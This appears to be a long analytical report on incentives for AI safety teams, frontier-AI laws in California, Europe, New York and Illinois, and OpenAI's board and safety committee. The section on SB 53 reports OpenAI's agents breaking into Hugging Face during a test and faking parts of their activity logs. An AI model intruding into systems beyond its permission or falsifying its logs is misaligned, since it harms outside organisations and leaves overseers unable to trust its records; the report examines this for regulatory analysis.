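Separating speed and safety work has a greater advantage over cutting the speed reward when the two tasks compete more strongly. In the simplified case with γ at 0.5, two employees who each do both jobs for the original rewards produce 2 units of speed effort and no safety effort. If one does only speed and the other only safety, they produce 1 unit of speed effort and 0.5 of safety effort. Keeping both employees on both jobs but cutting the speed reward to 0.6 gives nearly the same result, 0.93 and 0.53. With γ at 0.9, separation still produces 1 and 0.5, but if both employees did both jobs, the company would struggle to find a reward that led them to put effort into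 each. The case for a separate team is therefore strongest close to a deadline, when the tasks compete most.

Separation also has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. The engineers who built a model know it best, and if their jobs no longer include safety, they have less reason to raise concerns. The safety team then has to ask for information from people whose launch may be delayed if they give it. A team with a right to object but little knowledge of the model may have only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority.

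Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that this part of their analysis exaggerates an employer's ability to sort tasks into neat groups, and that a worker's output can't always be separated from its quality. An engineer writing code for a launch decides every few minutes how careful to be, and the company can't assign those decisions to someone else.

#### Limits on other work

An employer can also get people to focus more on a task by forbidding the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder an employee's main job is to measure, the more personal activities her employer should ban at work. They assume that it is easier to ban an activity than to limit the time she spends on it.

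Suppose an hour of safety testing is worth 1 to the company, but the tester gets only 0.2 from it because her work is hard to measure. She can also do favors for product teams, who may be grateful and perhaps help her get a better job later. The first hour of favors is worth about 1.5 to her, and the value falls steadily by 0.1 with each further hour. She spends 13 hours a week on favors, stopping when another hour would be worth no more to her than testing. Those favors are worth about 11 in total, whereas 13 hours of testing would have been worth 13, so the company should ban favors. If her reward for testing were 0.6 an hour, she would spend only nine hours on favors. They would be worth about 9.5, compared with 9 for the same hours of testing, so the company should allow them.

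Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to ban an activity that is more valuable than one it permits, because the more valuable activity may also take up too much time. This is an argument for telling safety reviewers not to take product work on the side, even when that work is useful. However, safety staff at AI companies learn what product teams are doing partly by working with them, so the rule could leave reviewers less informed.

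### When nobody knows what counts as success

A bonus formula needs a weight for each goal, which a vague mandate doesn't provide. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which has to reduce pollution at a "reasonable" cost to industry. Even if someone could measure both the pollution and the cost, a formal reward would have to set how much cost a given reduction in pollution justifies, and the right amount depends on technology, unemployment, weather and much else. A board that asks for "acceptable" risk has the same difficulty. To write a bonus formula, it would have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which the word "acceptable" doesn't specify.

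People still work hard to build a reputation where formal rewards are weak, a motive economists call career concerns. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models employees who try to influence employers' expectations of their future productivity. A tester might stay late because she expects a good result to lead to a promotion or a better offer elsewhere.

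Concern for reputation motivates people less when their goal is unclear. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, find that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing. If a safety team delays a launch by a month, an outsider who knows it was looking for hidden dangers may conclude that its members are thorough, while one who thinks its job was to clear the model quickly may conclude that they are slow. Observers who don't know which job the team was doing learn little about its ability from the delay, so its members gain less by doing either job well.

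The simplified case gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a tester's reputation is worth 1 per unit of effort on whichever task her superiors end up judging her by, and γ is 0.5. If she knows they will judge her on safety, she puts an effort of 1 into it. If she thinks they are equally likely to judge her on speed or safety, she puts 0.33 into each, so her total effort falls by a third. She does no safety work if she thinks the chance of being judged on it is one in three or less, as when she sees a 70 percent chance of being judged on speed.

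A board can therefore lose most of a team's safety work if the team merely suspects that the board values speed more, perhaps because the last person promoted had cleared a model early. Tirole makes a related point about officials, who may rationally settle on any of several missions, including ones that don't serve the public. Balancing several goals may not be in their interest, because excelling at one can improve their reputation more than a sensible compromise would.

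According to Dewatripont and his coauthors, having several missions reduces an agency's autonomy. This weakens the previous section's case for delegation, in which principals left decisions to agents who knew more than they did. A vague goal gives an agent more freedom to use its knowledge but less reason to put effort into using it well.

They also find that specialization strengthens officials' incentives and that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission. If safety testers publish their methods and look for jobs among people who value careful testing, their reputations depend less on what one chief executive wants. This probably works better for research that a company lets staff publish than for confidential release decisions.

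### Giving opposite causes to different people

Suppose a company offers a model only to selected customers. It asks one analyst to look for evidence that the model should be withdrawn and evidence that it is safe to release more widely. If she finds both, they cancel out and the company changes nothing, just as if she had found nothing. If her reward depends on whether the decision changes, she has a reason to stop after finding the first piece of evidence.

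*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) uses this kind of conflict to explain why organizations give opposed causes to different people, as courts do with prosecution and defense. Suppose each search has a 50 percent chance of finding something, and an analyst earns a bonus of 100 if the decision changes. If she searches for one side, she can expect 50. If she searches for both, the decision changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which also happens half the time, so she gains nothing from the second search. If two people instead take one side each and earn 100 when their own side wins, each can expect 25 from searching and nothing from staying idle. The company then gets both searches, provided each takes less than 25 worth of effort.

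A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the argument to contracts that reward people for the information they provide as well as for the decision that follows. It finds that an uninformed decision maker can hire partisans more cheaply than impartial experts. This gives a board some reason to want a safety team that argues against release, and to doubt that the team should always be "balanced". People who have to protect both the launch date and the public may not make the full case for either.

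The scheme needs a decision maker who can weigh the two cases. It also needs a fair contest, which is hard to arrange if the product side has more staff, controls the test data and talks to the chief executive every day. Losing must not harm anyone's career, or the losing side will soon stop arguing.

Tirole describes another use of opposed goals in government. A spending ministry may be lenient with a public company until the company runs a large deficit, when a stricter finance ministry takes over. Managers therefore try to avoid the deficit so that they can keep their lenient overseer. A developer could copy this by leaving ordinary releases to its executives and passing control to a stricter committee when a model reaches the threshold at which the company's own rules require more safeguards. Executives would then have a good reason to keep models below the threshold, but also a reason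 to doubt any test that puts one above it.

### When the monitor and the monitored cooperate

Opposed teams sometimes start to cooperate. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies a supervisor who reports to a principal on an agent's work and can form a coalition with the agent. Such coalitions can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the principal. In an AI developer, the safety team is the supervisor, the product managers are the agent and the board is the principal. If the managers also decide the safety team's pay, promotions and budget, they can easily reward the team for cooperating with them.

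Suppose managers will gain 10 from a launch if a tester leaves one bad result out of the safety report. They can't simply give her money, so they offer to support her promotion, which is worth half as much to her as what they give up to provide it. Since they would give up as much as 10, the board has to make reporting the result worth at least 5 to her to keep the report honest. If the board cuts the managers' gain to 4, the most they can offer is worth 2 to her, so a reward worth 2 is enough. Weaker rewards for speed therefore leave more time for safety work and reduce what managers would give up to suppress its results.

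Rewarding testers for bad news is risky if they can invent it. The arithmetic assumes that a tester can hide evidence but can't fake it, which is more plausible for a recorded test than for general unease. The board could also have an independent director, instead of the managers, decide the team's pay and promotions. Outside auditors paid by the companies they audit have a conflict of interest similar to that of testers whose managers set their pay.

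Managers and monitors can also collude before there is anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal in which the supervisor stops looking. They show that the principal can sometimes ignore the second kind of deal, if supervision is cheap and likely to find something. Testing for a new danger is usually neither cheap nor likely to find anything. An agreement not to look is also hard to prove afterward, whereas a false report leaves a document that others can check. Listing the required tests before the results are in makes it harder to leave one out unnoticed.

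### Pay, shares and staff who care about the mission

Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in meeting the company's security plans and milestones. This gives them a personal reason to care about security as well as sales. But the multitask problem also exists within security, because milestones reward only the work that someone has already listed. An executive could do well by fixing known weaknesses on schedule while nobody searches for new ones. A safety bonus that counted completed tests could go wrong in the same way. Combining a safety bonus with a smaller reward for speed would be safer than adding it to a large one.

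The effect of paying employees in shares is harder to judge. Shares reward them for the company's long-term value, which includes its reputation. Tirole notes that a government agency has no stock price to reflect such things. Employees with shares lose money if a disaster ruins the company, but they don't bear the harm to everyone else. Suppose an early release would add $1 billion to the company's value and carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the company $50 billion and other people $500 billion. The shareholders can expect to gain $0.5 billion from the release, while everyone else can expect to lose $5 billion. A safety team paid in shares would have the same financial incentive as other shareholders to favor the release.

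In theory, a reward for speed can reduce safety effort even in people who care about safety. Many people who work on safety would object that they took the job because they care about the outcome, and that a bonus wouldn't change how they test a model. The reward for safety in the simplified case could just as well be conscience as money, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their teaching example that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay. If a tester's concern for safety is worth 0.8 to her and speed earns nothing, her safety effort is 0.8. With a speed reward of 1, it falls to 0.4, even though she cares as much as before. If her concern is worth 2, she ignores the speed reward completely.

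The objection is right about sufficiently committed people, and a company can try to hire them. But it is a weaker defense of the company's whole system of rewards, because pay and promotion also determine who stays and who sets the launch dates. A few committed testers can't do much if everyone above them was promoted for shipping on time.

Commitment to a mission can also make people work faster. An employee who believes the public is safer if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones may work all night to beat a competitor, even without a bonus. Flat pay won't slow that employee down, so the board or the law has to set a limit that doesn't depend on what staff want.

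## What the laws require of AI developers, and what they leave undefined

The law mostly doesn't limit how much catastrophic risk a developer may accept. The statutes on frontier models require each developer to write down how it will manage that risk and then follow that plan, but the developer decides how much risk is too much. If the directors in the invented case asked their lawyers what "acceptable" means, the lawyers would have to say that the company is supposed to define it.

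### Ordering a company to plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. A government that wants a safer factory can tell the owner which equipment to install or limit the factory's emissions. Under management-based regulation, it orders the owner to study the factory's hazards and write a plan for controlling them, without dictating the plan's contents. Food safety is one of their main examples. American regulators require seafood and meat processors to work out where contamination could enter their production lines and to set limits at those points, such as a minimum cooking temperature. An inspector doesn't know each plant well enough to choose the limits, but can check whether the plant chose sensible ones and kept to them.

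Coglianese and Lazer argue that the approach suits industries where companies differ a lot and where the government can't easily measure the result it wants. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since nobody can measure the chance that a model will help cause a disaster the way they can count bacteria in a batch of fish. It only partly meets the first, because a handful of companies build similar products by similar methods, although each new model may differ a lot from the last.

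Planning becomes a paper exercise when the company has little reason of its own to control the hazard and the regulator can't tell a good plan from a bad one. A fish processor is under pressure on both counts, because it loses customers if it poisons them and any inspector can check its temperatures with a thermometer. Without those pressures, the easiest response is to write a document that covers every required heading and change nothing in the plant.

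Regulators also choose how much to require. A Massachusetts law of 1989, another of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, makes manufacturers plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plan. The hope is that planning will lead managers to savings they want to make anyway. That is plausible for chemicals, which cost money to buy and throw away, but less so for a safeguard that delays a launch, so a law on frontier AI needs to require developers to carry out their plans as well.

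### California: a plan the company must follow

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the use of outside assessors and the company's internal governance. No official has to approve the framework, and an analysis for the California Legislature noted that the bill set no particular standards for it and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

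The statute's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. A one in ten chance of 60 deaths and a one in ten million chance of 60 deaths both meet the size threshold, and the developer makes the first judgment about which of them is "material".

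Developers must also describe how they review the "adequacy" of their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. The statute does not define "adequacy" or "extensively."

SB 53 adds a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that don't comply with their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can seek it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described it in a California State Senate release as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. The penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that says it will halt a release if a model scores above 20 percent on a named test breaks the law by releasing at 21 percent, while one that says it will "apply appropriate safeguards" has hardly any way to break its word. Because the frameworks are published, outsiders can compare them and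 criticize the evasive ones, which partly offsets the incentive to be vague.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million, which a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in 2025 cut the maximum from $10 million. The amendments also dropped companies' assessments of the risks from internal use from the public disclosures, so the state now receives confidential summaries instead.

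SB 53 gives some protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The two worried testers in the invented case would have to guess whether one strange result gives them reasonable cause. They could instead use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, and the company must share reports from that channel with its directors at least once a quarter. The competitor's launch is next week, so the directors might not see the testers' report until two months after their own model came out.

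### Europe: criteria for "acceptable" risk

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and maintain an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. The article doesn't define how much mitigation is enough.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, while other companies must do so by other adequate means. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the word "acceptable", which troubles the invented safety team. Signatories must set out in advance how they will determine whether a model's risks are acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers, generally based on what a model can do,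 add a safety margin, and justify these choices. They may go ahead with development or release only if they find the risks acceptable by their own criteria.

Directors who had signed the Code could not give their team only the word "acceptable" a week before a launch. They could still choose any tiers and margin they could defend to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Like California, Europe lets the developer write the test, but it requires a more specific test and gives a regulator clearer grounds for questioning it.

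The chapter is also more specific than SB 53 about who inside the company is responsible for what. A committee of the board oversees systemic risk, while executives are responsible for the risks that arise from their activities. Another executive supports and monitors the work and may not also run activities that could create the risk, such as research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance that the system works. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this separation. The company must also give these people "appropriate" staff, money, computing power and access to information. This is probably the most useful duty in the Code for a safety team that gets five days for its tests, but "appropriate" is as vague as "acceptable", and the Code requires no tiers or margins here.

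### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident rather than California's 15 days. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The table compares the two states' laws with Europe's.

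| Law | Who writes the safety test | Who judges it | Maximum penalty | Words left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | "Material" risk, "adequacy" of safeguards, "extensively" |
| EU, Article 55 | The developer, within the Code's requirements if it signs | The European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Acceptable" risk, "adequate" security, "appropriate" resources |
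| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The new state office, and a court if the attorney general sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Largely the same as California's |

For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A finance director would care about a penalty that large.

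Illinois has gone further than the other states in checking developers' compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes it as the first law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits are annual and start in 2028. OpenAI endorsed the bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws.

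How much the audits achieve depends on what auditors have to judge. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will pass a company that follows a weak one. If auditors also have to judge whether the framework is good enough, they need a standard to judge it by. Unless the state sets that standard, a private auditing firm will set it instead of the developer.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these subjects is a limit on risk. All three laws also let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In SB 53, this option covers incident reporting, and the federal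 requirements must be at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. Jonathan Snow of that office told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators OpenAI had chosen to admit.

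SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

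The first three are easy to rule out. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody reported a death or injury, and the damage was nowhere near the scale the law calls catastrophic. The fourth is harder to rule out. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, and the exercise was a test of cybersecurity skills, not obviously designed to bring out deception. If it wasn't, the answer depends on whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". No court has interpreted that phrase, and another official might have read it differently.

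SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. OpenAI therefore had to plan for this kind of event but, on the state's reading, did not have to tell anyone when it happened. The statute also has two definitions of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights counts under the whistleblower protections if it causes property damage, but under the reporting rules it has to hurt someone. The gap in reporting was partly deliberate, since the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

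Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That is possible but can't be tested, and he had an interest in saying so, since the bill had been vetoed and he was running for Congress. The question now is how far to lower the reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A duty to report any loss of control could also overwhelm the office with trivial cases, such as an agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to.

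That problem looks manageable, since even a small office could handle the 80 or so incidents in the attorney general's complaint against OpenAI. The state could also tie the duty to an event that engineers can see in their records, such as a model entering an outside organization's systems without permission. A rule would work well here because it is much easier to determine whether that happened than whether catastrophic risk "materially increased".

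### What California may add

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also told them to speed up two new laws on auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 deals with what the auditors should measure.

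SB 813 comes closest to having the state define adequate safety, though it leaves most of the definition to be written later. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June 2026 version of the bill, which would create a seven-member commission, including two representatives of businesses that develop or use AI, to write two sets of standards. Minimum standards would help auditors judge whether a system meets existing state law. Advanced standards would identify systems that go well beyond it, and would include whether a system's level of risk is "appropriate" to its purpose and to the severity and likelihood of harm.

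The legislature would thus leave a commission to define the word. This is still better than leaving it to each developer, because the commission has to publish its standards and review them every year. Under the June text, however, failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable. For SB 53's frameworks, a minimum standard based on existing law would also have an auditor check the company against whatever it had written itself.

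Under the recommendations that Newsom published on November 18, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, including a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and auditor licenses that the state could revoke for lack of independence or skill. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom the legislature had removed from SB 53 before passing it. Disclosure would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, as described in Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI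 plan* (2026).

The most drastic proposal is a power to shut down a model. Officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to an Anadolu Agency report relayed in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. "Compelling" and "serious" are vague too, but the state would interpret them first, whereas under SB 53 the company interprets the law's vague terms first and the attorney general has to sue to challenge its reading.

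None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

The federal government still relies on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord resembles management-based regulation, but no regulator or court can enforce it. It might have a little legal force in California, where SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer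 that falsely claimed to have the accord's controls could be breaking that rule.

### Should developers write their own test?

The argument for loose duties is that a precise law would quickly go out of date. This happened to SB 53's list of reportable incidents, which legislators wrote in 2025 and which did not cover the first well-known incident in 2026. The law's broad framework duty has held up better because it already covered models that get around oversight. Singer and colleagues defend this design as "trust but verify", and also want public bodies to check the companies' claims.

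California has trusted AI developers more than it has checked their compliance. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. The law is also less adaptable than its defenders suggest. The Department of Technology must consider every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers, but nobody has a similar duty to review how much risk those developers may take.

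The shortage of independent experts makes checking harder. Of the people who wrote or advised on Singer and colleagues' report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the Office of Emergency Services. These moves show how few people the state can recruit who are able to tell an AI company that its framework is poor, though they don't discredit the report.

The objection that developers set their own standards is therefore strongest where nobody else can judge whether they meet them. A company that writes a demanding framework takes on legal duties that a less careful competitor avoids, and it may delay every launch by weeks. A shared minimum standard would reduce that disadvantage, which may be one reason some developers want one. The Assembly committee quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling for an aviation-style system with mandatory outside testing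 of frontier models and the power to block releases that fail. The requirement would apply to Anthropic's rivals as well as to Anthropic.

### When a weak minimum lowers safety

A minimum can do harm if it is too low and applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that build a product in turn. A creator makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. In the simplest version, the creator brings the product's safety up to β₀ and the specialist then raises it to β₁. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each pays for its own work:

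Creator's gain = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Specialist's gain = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the creator's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each company. Because of the squared terms, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Then suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the creator, to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the creator now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it does no safety work. The specialist does all of it, barely breaks even, and stops at 0.49. The table shows this case and several others.

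| Legal minimum | Creator's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Creator's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Creator 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

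With these numbers, a minimum for the specialist lowers safety if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the creator does better by keeping its earlier choice, and above it, the law raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind, some weak minimum lowers safety, provided both companies get a share of the revenue. They also find this effect in simulations where the companies choose performance as well as safety.

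The last row of the table helps explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. The creator and the specialist both earn more with regulation than without it, and the product is twice as safe. The law makes the specialist's promise credible. If the two companies only agreed privately to do the extra work, the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised once the creator had done its part.

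The model assumes that everyone can measure safety on a single scale and that penalties are strict enough to make companies comply. Neither is true of a duty to have "adequate" safeguards. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, so companies provide some without being required to. If they provided none, a low minimum would have no voluntary safety work to displace. Protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers is probably closer to that case, although developers do spend money on it, partly to protect their reputations.

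The backfiring result also does not apply directly to SB 53, whose duties fall on the companies that create frontier models. It is a better warning against proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and not the underlying models. Something similar could happen within one company if the board judges safety only at the final review. If researchers know that the safety team must bring every model up to the minimum before release, they have less reason to deal with problems during training, when they may be easier to fix, and the team then finds those problems a week before release.

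## How boards hold power over safety decisions

When a statute lets a company decide how much risk is acceptable, the board can make that decision itself or leave it to managers. Most boards have the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and stop a release, but whether they can use it depends on what they know and whether others cooperate, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

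OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the whole business. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. On November 17 of that year, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details.

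The board had the right to fire Altman. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of these employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

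Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority explains part of this. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, so the directors knew too little to oversee Altman closely. But the board lost mainly because the staff could leave. It controlled OpenAI's models and computers, but these would have been worth much less if nine-tenths of the employees had gone to Microsoft.

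Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is a poor test of whether a board can act on safety grounds. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the directors acted because they had stopped trusting him, not because of concerns about product safety. Directors who had published evidence of a dangerous model might have kept more of the staff on their side. A milder measure, such as delaying a release, might also have worked better. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive probably wouldn't resign over a three-week delay, so the power to delay a release may be more useful to a board than the power to dismiss.

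### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a release. OpenAI set up the committee in 2024 with Altman as a member. He left the committee the same year, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

In 2025 the committee became part of a bargain with two states. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so that it could raise money more easily. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could object. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object in return for promises set out in a memorandum of understanding. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, OpenAI Group.

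Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, obtained much the same promises. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both states' power over OpenAI's board therefore came from charity law, which they couldn't have used to make the same demands of a developer that no charity controls.

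Clause 8 of California's memorandum requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. In the invented case, a director could properly vote for release because she thinks humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful company, but not because the competitor would otherwise take customers. If she voted for release, nobody could prove which reason persuaded her.

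The foundation's finances make the distinction even harder to draw. It held 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, so a release that added $1 billion to the company's value would have added about $260 million to the foundation's assets, which it can spend on charity. The foundation also gets more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the original plan, warned in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that this could bias the SSC toward speed. Clause 8 is probably most useful to a director who already wants to delay a release, because it gives her a legal answer to shareholders who complain.

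Clause 9 gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the foundation and the company. Clause 11 lets the SSC require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it. The committee can therefore block the release of a model that passes every listed test but then does something alarming that no test covered.

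The committee's power before a release is less clear. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, when there was no release to halt. The committee's remit includes "model development", so it can presumably also demand safeguards for training and tests. The details depend on the contract and a September 2024 board document, and OpenAI has published neither.

#### What the chair can find out

Under clause 10, the SSC's chair, Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything more they get about safety and security. He therefore gets the same safety information as the directors, but this doesn't help him if managers keep all of them uninformed. If the two testers' worrying result never leaves the safety team's files, clause 10 gives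 him no right to see it.

Clause 13 could fill that gap. It requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, resources, research and access to employees that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. Kolter could therefore ask for ten full-time analysts to read test results and talk to testers. If each cost $1 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would earn enough to cover all ten for a year in about nine hours. The expense is hardly an obstacle. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of any dispute over staff.

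Clauses 17 and 18 give the attorney general's office its own sources of information. The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Its senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. Neither requirement covers the SSC, so the office could hold every scheduled meeting without speaking to the people who can halt a release. The office can hire experts at the foundation's expense only to review major transactions, such as a change of control, so the memorandum provides no money for an expert to check OpenAI managers' claims that a model's safeguards are adequate.

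### What the committee is known to have done

During the SSC's first year, the public knew almost nothing about how it used its powers. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

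This is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, but it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the length of the delays or the committee's concerns. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays did them little harm. Two delays of unknown length don't show whether managers would accept a delay to their most valuable release.

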